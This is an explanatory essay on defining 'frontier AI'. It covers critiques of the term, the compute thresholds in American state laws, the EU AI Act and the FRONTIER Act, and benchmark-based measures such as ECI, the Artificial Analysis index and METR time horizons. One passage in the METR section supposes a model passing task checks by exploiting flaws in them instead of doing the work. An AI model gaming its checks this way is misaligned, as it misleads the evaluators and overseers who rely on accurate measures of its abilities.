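Some critics object to the word "frontier" more than to its definitions. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier criticize the metaphor in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). In American history, they argue, talk of a frontier was a "permission structure", a story that made it seem acceptable to take land and exploit people. They fear that AI companies are using the same story. During the gold rush of the 1840s, miners who trespassed on public land could still claim the gold they found. In their view, AI companies similarly trained models on copyrighted work and hoped that the law wouldn't catch up. They also mention Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing data for OpenAI, including descriptions of murder and rape.

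The essay qualifies these comparisons, saying that low pay "surely can't be equated" with slavery. It shows that AI companies behave like settlers and miners in some ways, but it doesn't show that the word "frontier" encourages this behaviour. Companies would have had the same financial reasons to use cheap labour and free data if everyone had called their products "advanced models". Sanders and Schneier also date the use of "frontier AI" for the models behind chatbots to 2018, but the examples Nerlich found from that year are about research.

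The history of "frontier" in policy also doesn't fit the title of Sanders and Schneier's essay very well. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards and discussed licences for developers, so the term entered policy as part of an argument for more control. Still, the Institute for Law & AI points out that metaphors can affect policy agendas and the development of technology, and a word that suggests open land may make strict rules seem out of place. Sanders and Schneier worry in particular that the word supports the idea of a race against China in which restraint is too risky for America.

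"Frontier" is also a compliment, because it suggests that the people who build these models are pioneers. In the Forum's case, the founding companies wrote the definition that decides who can join. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because it can mean either innovation or a threat to humanity. A company can benefit from both meanings. The definition based on danger may not make the label less attractive, since a model that might be dangerous must also be powerful.

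Stilgoe's main complaint was about which risks got attention. Before the 2023 summit, he wrote that the British government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". He and others planned to discuss issues such as policing, workers' rights and the climate at a separate event the day before the summit. Gina Helfrich, who works on AI ethics, has argued for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether. As Ravindran and colleagues summarise it, critics who call frontier AI hype object that the term directs attention to hypothetical disasters and away from harm that AI is already doing.

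The World Internet Conference finds that crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm, so the claim that the risks are imaginary has become harder to defend. It concedes to the critics that researchers still don't understand well what could trigger a catastrophe.

The point about attention has held up better. A hiring program that rejects women or a cheap tool for making fake nude pictures may harm many people without being near the frontier. Toner and Fist concede that discrimination, disinformation and job losses don't come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that governments would neglect them by regulating only frontier AI. Sexton concedes something similar and cites an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, which punishes whoever shares them, regardless of the tool used.

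Defenders of the term reply that policymakers need a name for the few models whose risks people understand least. Brundage and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, the most capable systems are the least understood because they are new and nobody has had much time to find out what they can do. What auditors learn by examining these systems early can also guide safeguards for weaker models that later reach the same abilities. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not be only about them.

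This is a good argument for having the category, and it supports the definition based on rank more than the other two. It isn't much of an argument for the word "frontier", since "the most capable models" would describe the same category with less glamour and no colonial image. But a new name wouldn't settle whether the biology model or the small copy belongs in the category, or how far behind the leader a model can fall and still count.

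## How laws draw the line around frontier models

Legislators have to define the category precisely, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that if the scope is unclear, some companies will pay for precautions the law doesn't require and others will break it by accident. American lawmakers have mostly settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, but it lets developers and officials dispute which side of it a model belongs on.

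### The definitions compared

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came first, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In California, SB 1047 had two quite different definitions in 2024 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which made California the first state with a law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois then adopted SB 53's definition almost word for word.

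In the U.S. House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July they introduced one part of it as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

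The table's entries for the three state laws come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Text and status | Compute threshold | Revenue or cost test | Capability test | Who may update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | In its general definition, but not in the interim rule on reporting | Commerce Department |
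| California SB 1047, May 2024 version (never law) | Over 10²⁶ | None | As an alternative: likely to match a 2024 model trained with over 10²⁶ | The definition names nobody |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶, or at least 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | None | A state agency from 2027, for the compute figures only |
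| California SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year in revenue, for "large" developers | None | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 (takes effect January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | None | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | None | The General Assembly, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 |
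| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over three years, in two tiers | None | An Under Secretary of Commerce, who may only raise the thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Over 10²⁵ creates a presumption | None | Yes, "high-impact capabilities" | European Commission |

The executive order's general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. This definition is close to the danger-based one that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed three months earlier, and it shares the drawback that a company must assess a model's danger before applying it. The duty to report therefore depended on compute alone until the Commerce Department wrote a technical rule.

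The order's lower threshold of 10²³ was meant for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It could have covered the dangerous biology model from the previous section, which falls outside the state laws because they apply only to foundation models trained on a "broad data set".

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have covered smaller models as training methods improved, because a model could qualify through either its compute or its expected performance. The final version would have covered only increasingly large models as computing became cheaper, because it required both enough compute and a training cost above $100 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations cost more than that at the time, so the cost test made no immediate difference. But if such a run had cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing had then halved every two years, only runs above 8 × 10²⁶ operations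 would have cost enough to count by 2030.

New York's original RAISE Act also combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* says that it covered distilled models as well. The amendment the governor signed in March 2026 removed both provisions. The amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

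The revenue test matters because most of the duties fall on large developers. In California, any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado notes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.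 It considers seven criteria, including benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The EU can therefore exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it without passing a new law, which no American state can do, but a company with a model near the threshold has less certainty about its duties.

### Working out a model's training compute

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb from the first section is:

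Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that each parameter needs for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need:

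6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is six times the EU's threshold, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. It is 60% of the American threshold, so the model wouldn't count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, however capable it was. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train the model on just over 33 trillion tokens.

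The calculation assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the hypothetical model used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 6 × 10²⁴, below both lines. The total parameter count that a company announces is therefore not enough to work out which laws apply.

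The formula also covers only the initial training. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act add the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. If the developer of the hypothetical model used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model would become a frontier model after its initial training.

The law is less clear if a second company downloads the model and does the extra training itself. The total is still 1.1 × 10²⁶, which seems to make the result a frontier model. But AGORA's copy of California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train one, and the second company used less than half of it. Read literally, the law would then allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer.

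An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have clarified that a company isn't responsible for versions of its model that an unrelated company creates, and that the second company counts as a frontier developer if it meets the definition with respect to its own version. The enacted definitions don't include this clause.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators were drawn to compute for the advantages Toner and Fist saw in it, which are that developers can measure it and estimate it in advance. Parameter count and the amount of data share these advantages, but compute correlates more closely with performance and is difficult to manipulate, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. One reason is that compute reflects both parameters and data. A threshold for parameters alone would miss a fairly small model trained on an enormous amount of text, and a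 threshold for data alone would miss a huge model trained on less.

When California's Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how easily they can determine this, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third. A capability test does badly on the first, because developers can't test a model before they train it.

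This explains the choice of compute better than it explains the choice of 10²⁶. Maldonado objects that the legal thresholds have "no strong technical basis". No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when Biden's order adopted that figure. The first to do so was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. If the aim was to prepare for the next generation and leave current products alone, it made sense to put the line somewhere above the models of 2023. But that doesn't show that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ operations.

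### How compute comes apart from capability

Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

Better algorithms are one cause, because they let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold. The real rate may be faster or slower, but any steady improvement would eventually let equally capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

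Developers can also start from an already capable model. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists methods including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. The state laws may treat pruning and distillation differently. A company that prunes its own frontier model is modifying an existing model, so the compute for the original training run probably still counts. A distilled student is a new model with its own training run, and without New York's deleted provision, the state definitions don't clearly count the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

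Reinforcement learning has also made capability harder to predict from compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI and could be wrong. If it is right, more reinforcement learning on a smaller model can improve capability more than a larger initial training run, and ranking the two models by training compute would place the less capable one higher.

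No training threshold counts the computing a model does when answering a question. That computing can greatly affect performance, as it did in the plain harness, where GPT-6 Astra's scores differed between low and maximum reasoning effort. A user with a large budget may draw out abilities that the developer's tests at a lower setting didn't reveal.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and still use them as a first filter. A threshold that catches most of the models worth examining is useful even if it misses some, provided that officials have another way to reach those. The EU does, because it has the power to designate models. California, New York and Illinois have no such power, so the threshold alone determines which models their laws cover. California's legislators acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may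 one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### How many models will cross each line

The forecasts come from work that Epoch AI published in 2025, as reported by Sexton and Maldonado.

| Threshold | By mid-2025 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | At least 30 | Not given | 357 |
| 10²⁶ (American) | A handful | About 30 | 239 |

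Figures like 239 are far less exact than they look, because they depend on how much companies will spend on training several years from now. If more developers get better results from smaller training runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, the true numbers could be much lower. It is more certain that the count will rise, because a model that has crossed a fixed threshold stays above it.

On these forecasts, the difference between the two thresholds will also matter less. In mid-2025, only a few of the models above the EU's threshold were also above the American one, but by 2030 about two thirds would be.

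Maldonado thinks this defeats the purpose of the category, because a line meant for a few exceptional models would impose reports and audits on hundreds, many of them harmless. The number of models overstates the burden, though, because one company may make dozens of them and write a single risk plan for them all. In California, a smaller developer that crosses the 10²⁶ threshold in 2030 would have only the lighter duties. The objection is more serious in the EU, where the heavier duties don't depend on a company's revenue, although developers there can try to rebut the presumption.

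### Which way should the line move?

People who agree that a fixed threshold will become outdated can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs get larger. If it is meant to cover models that can do a certain amount of damage, the threshold should fall as better algorithms let smaller training runs produce the same abilities. In that case, better defences could justify raising it again, but not the mere fact that other training runs had grown.

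California's law seems intended to track the frontier, since it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking better algorithms into account. But the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

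Moving the line can also take a long time. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates from several American agencies that issuing a rule takes between six months and more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration's average is three and a half years. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about 11 in that time, more than the gap between the EU's threshold and the American one. Minor changes to a definition might be quicker, and Congress can authorise a faster procedure.

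Giving officials more freedom creates legal risks, because American courts may reject an agency's claim to authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly granted it. A definition in a statute is harder to challenge but also harder to change. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a middle course, in which Congress ties a definition to an outside standard and accepts its future versions in advance. Congress did this when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published list of medicines and their quality standards. An expert body could maintain a similar standard for frontier models, but companies would have good reason to try to influence the choice of experts, who would decide which companies the law covered.

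### Capability tests

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would have the advantage of covering a distilled copy that could guide an amateur through making a virus, while excluding an enormous model that turned out to be mediocre.

The main weakness is that the test can be run only once the model exists, and the result depends on how someone runs it. Companies now choose the harness that makes their models look best, but a legal test would give those that want to avoid regulation a reason to choose a poor one and score badly. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference the harness can make.

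The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was meant to avoid the delay by relying on how well a model "could reasonably be expected" to perform. A developer could judge that before training, but only by guessing, and a court might have had to decide years later whether the guess was reasonable. A single score would be easier for a court to apply, if people could agree on one.

### Thresholds relative to the largest model

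A law could instead cover every model trained with at least, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This would keep the category small as training runs grew, without anyone having to amend the law.

If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and the hypothetical model with 6 × 10²⁵ would be covered. If a rival then completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶ and the hypothetical model would no longer be covered. Its developer could then stop monitoring it for misuse, even though the model had not changed.

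Developers would also have trouble finding out where the line was. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish at least the largest. The line could also move while a model was in training. These problems remove much of the appeal of using compute, and the model trained with the most compute may not be the most capable.

Van Arsdale and Frazier mention a different kind of comparison, used by the Food and Drug Administration for generic drugs. A manufacturer that shows its drug is similar enough to an approved one gets a less rigorous review. A regulator could likewise closely examine the first model to reach a new level of ability and ask less of later models that resemble it. The regulator could then focus on what is new while keeping older models under the rules. It would need a good way to decide when two models are similar,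 which is much harder than comparing the ingredients of two pills because a small change in training can remove a model's safeguards.

### Rules for companies

The third alternative is to regulate companies by their size or AI spending. The state laws already do this in part, because a developer's obligations depend on its revenue once one of its models crosses the compute threshold. New York also exempts universities engaged in academic research.

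The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. A "large" frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers are assessed by an independent, government-licensed organisation on whether they are managing catastrophic risk adequately.

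These tests can give opposite results for companies that have trained similar models. An AI company with $100 million in annual revenue and $700 million in annual AI spending would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. A phone game maker with $2 billion in revenue and $300 million in AI spending would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. The federal result seems more sensible in both cases, because AI spending is a better guide to what a company might build than revenue, which may come from other products.

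But the bill requires both revenue and spending to count a company as large. A research company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing wouldn't qualify, even though it might have the most capable model. The June draft would have exempted such a company altogether, because it required every frontier developer to have more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company spending just under $1 billion could cross the spending threshold by hiring more people to make its models safer.

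A law could also drop the definition of a frontier model and cover every company whose AI spending exceeded a certain amount. The company would know in advance whether it was covered, and an accountant could check. The rules could then apply to its unreleased models, distilled copies and the software it builds around them, without anyone counting the operations used to train each model. They could also stay in place if training methods changed again.

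However, such a rule could cover companies it shouldn't and miss groups it should cover. A car manufacturer might spend billions on self-driving software that couldn't help anyone make a weapon, while ten people might spend very little to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and then share the result with everyone. Limiting the rule to companies that develop general-purpose models would fix the first problem fairly easily, but it would bring back part of the definition that the rule was supposed to replace. The second problem is harder, because a spending threshold low enough to cover the ten people would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

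## Why there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to the frontier

If every model had one agreed score for its overall ability, a law or an industry body could define the frontier as every model within a set distance of the top score. Several organisations publish overall scores, which easily separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026 but differ on which recent model is best and how far behind the others are.

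One obstacle is that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A test can't show which of two models is better if both get nearly full marks or both fail completely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models that would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Anyone who wants to compare models across several years therefore has to combine results from different tests.

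### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, as Epoch AI explains. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded and whose team included two of its researchers. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how able the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

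The symbols mean the following:

- score(m, b) is the share of the marks that model m gets on benchmark b.
- C_m is the model's ability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models get better.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

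A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on one with a slope of 3. A steep slope means the tasks are about equally hard, so a model that can do one can probably do most of the others.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose three models have these results on two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1:

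| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 70% |

If the difficulty of the easy benchmark is set at 0, A's ability is also 0, because A scored 50% on it. B's 90% on the same benchmark gives it an ability of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 2.2. C's 70% on the hard benchmark puts its ability ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above that difficulty, at about 3.05. This is about three units above A's ability.

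Real results are less tidy than this, because one benchmark may rank B above C while another ranks C above B. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

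Epoch rescales these numbers for its public index (ECI). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues list two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch used the earlier one, with an ability of 1.81, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points and GPT-4 would score 125. Epoch's tables list GPT-4 at 125.8, so the conversion is about right.

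An ECI score has no natural zero, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% better than one that scores 150. To make the scores easier to interpret, Epoch AI publishes curves showing what a model with a given ECI should score on each benchmark.

The index is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty because hardly any model has done well on them yet. This is a problem for measuring the frontier because the newest and hardest tests are the ones that distinguish the leading models.

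### An average of the latest tests

The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests, most of which the firm runs itself under standard conditions. ECI, by contrast, relies partly on results other people obtained with different harnesses, and it uses each model's best score on each benchmark.

In version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, which consists of office projects based on thousands of files. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so Astra's lead on it added about 0.7 points to its index score relative to Fable's. If Terminal-Bench had counted for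 20%, the lead would have added 1.4 points, and Astra might well have come first.

Astra also ranked first on ECI, at 167, but without a tie. A few days into September, Fable 5.1 led version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, with Astra second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Someone looking for the most capable model that month could therefore have got three different answers from two reputable sources.

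Artificial Analysis' revisions to its index affect the scores more than the ranks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, according to *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 47 on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 on version 4.3. Both lost 12 points because the firm had made the index harder. Six companies had a model above 50 in July, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had one on version 4.3.

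An earlier revision had an even larger effect. According to The Decoder, the best score was 73 on version 3 and 50 on version 4.0. A law that defined a frontier model as one scoring at least 60 would have covered several models under version 3 but none under version 4.0.

The mixture of skills that the index measures also changes, while its name stays the same. In June 2026, the test with the largest weight was Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a benchmark of economic work, which counted for 20% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to its version history, the firm halved that weight in September and removed the test in October.

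There are good reasons for these changes. Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and keeping it would have made them look more alike than they are. The firm has also put more weight on private questions and answers, which developers can't easily train their models on. These made up 45% of the index in version 4.3. But old and new scores aren't comparable until the firm has retested the old models. In his online gallery of model designs, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) sensibly keeps scores from different versions apart and records the date he copied them. In early November, 87 of his 110 models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0.

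ECI is less affected by new tests, because it assigns a hard benchmark a high difficulty instead of lowering every model's score. Its scores still move a little as new results come in. Epoch scored OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its tables and 142.7 in a later one.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is appealing because people understand its unit. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then gives the tasks to a model. It fits a logistic curve to the results to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

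Behind the different units, the method is close to ECI's. METR uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty of a task, whereas Epoch works out difficulty from how well models do. The results are also similar. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and used the rest to check it:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65. METR's figures in January 2026 were 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while formulas based on a single benchmark typically accounted for only 62%.

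The time horizon no longer works well for the best models. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A tester can find the task length at which success falls to 50% only with enough tasks that are too long for the model. If the model still succeeds at 60% of the longest ones, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and small changes in the fit can move that point by many hours. METR also cautioned that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust.

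Scoring is another problem, because a capable model may pass a task's automatic check without doing the task. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes four properly, passes three by exploiting a flaw in the check, and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts the exploits as successes, 40% if the tester counts them as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out. Counting the exploits as successes or leaving them out puts the model's horizon above eight hours, while counting them as failures puts it below.

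None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting exploits as successes rewards cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which may be false. Leaving them out discards information about the tasks where models tend to cheat. The more often models cheat, the more the horizon depends on this choice.

The 50% success rate is also a choice. An employer who needs work to be right 80% of the time would care more about the task length at which a model succeeds that often, which is shorter. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons if one is less consistent on short tasks.

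### Is there one underlying ability?

ECI describes a model well only if a single number is enough to predict the model's performance on most tests. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't strictly true and that they chose one number for simplicity, to see whether it would give informative results.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 25, it accounted for 71%. ECI also agrees with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Among 53 models that had both scores, Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93.

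The exceptions follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and some did worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

A single ability score for each model can't explain how Astra and Fable 5.1 compare, because the model with the higher score would lead on every benchmark, apart from chance. Besides leading on Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 33.2% to Fable's 26.2% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents, but Fable led on AA-Briefcase.

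A model's scores in different subjects are not enough to show where it is weak. Raschka scores Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The gap may mean that the model is bad at science, or only that the science tests are harder. To tell which, one has to check whether models with similar scores for knowledge work do better at science.

The overall correlations are strong despite these exceptions because they come from models released over several years. Height predicts reading ability well among children aged five to fifteen, since older children are both taller and better at reading, but it predicts almost nothing about reading among ten-year-olds. Similarly, newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so one number can account for most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That number may still be a poor guide to which of two models from the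 same month is better at a particular job.

The correlations also don't show that models have a single general ability. More computing power and better training methods improve many skills at once, which alone would make the scores rise together. A stricter test would use only models released within a few months of each other and check whether two numbers per model predict the scores much better than one.

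The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used with some confidence to measure how fast models improved between 2023 and 2026. It is less useful to a regulator who needs to decide whether a particular model is among the leaders, because that decision depends on small differences between models, which a single number captures worst. Epoch's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering help with this, but they give several frontiers instead of one.

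### Distance in months

People often express the distance to the frontier as time, by saying that one company is six months behind another. A simple estimate divides the gap in scores by the yearly rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.55 units a year and that the top ten models in late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of each other. That puts the tenth model a little over four months behind the first. Their range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives a lag of three and a half to just over five months.

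Comparing release dates would be even simpler, but it can be badly misleading. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so by release date they were equally close to the frontier, even though Opus was clearly more capable.

A third way is to measure how long ago the best model first reached the slower company's current score, which is probably what most people mean by a lag. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), launched on 16 July 2026 and scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only two other models. These were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier, and evidently Claude Fable 5, which had gone straight to first place around 10 June. By this measure, open-weight models were about five weeks behind.

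However, Artificial Analysis noted in mid-June that Fable 5 wasn't available at the time. If only models that people can use count towards the frontier, the lag may have been as short as a week. If companies' unreleased models count as well, it was probably longer than five weeks, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

A model's overall lag can also differ from its lag on a particular skill. Predicting when criminals will be able to download a model as good at cyberattacks as today's best requires the lag on cyber tasks. An open-weight model might be a month behind in general and a year behind at breaking into networks, or the reverse, depending on what its developer trained it to do. The danger-based definitions of a frontier model would need a separate lag for each kind of danger.

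A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same difference in ability takes half as many months to cross, so a company can appear to be catching up when its model is as far behind as before.

### The 12-month rule on one day

Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, a model is frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the rule doesn't need a fixed number of points. With ECI as the measure, a model met this test on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, if it scored higher than every other model that had been widely deployed since 3 September 2025 or earlier.

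OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so it had been out for almost 13 months. Its ECI of 150.0 is the score to exceed. The figure that Gringras and Salahshoor report for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Epoch's April data.

| Model | ECI | Difference from GPT-5 | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | +17 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | −0.1 | No |

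GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model although it is about 16 points behind Astra. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a major new version in a model family typically gains about 12 points, so by their standard the gap is more than a generation. Opus 4.5 doesn't count as a frontier model, even though it is only 0.6 points behind GPT-5 Pro.

A lead of half a point would raise a score of 50% to only about 52% on a benchmark with a slope of 3. Epoch's revision of o1's score was almost as large, so GPT-5 Pro could lose its status because of new test results for models that people no longer use. The answer might be different again on the Artificial Analysis index.

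The date matters just as much. On 6 August 2026, GPT-5 hadn't yet been out for a year. Among the older models that Ho and colleagues list, o3 and Grok 4 scored highest, at about 147 on Epoch's scale. If no other model that old scored higher, Opus 4.5 was a frontier model that day but not the next, when GPT-5 had been out for a year.

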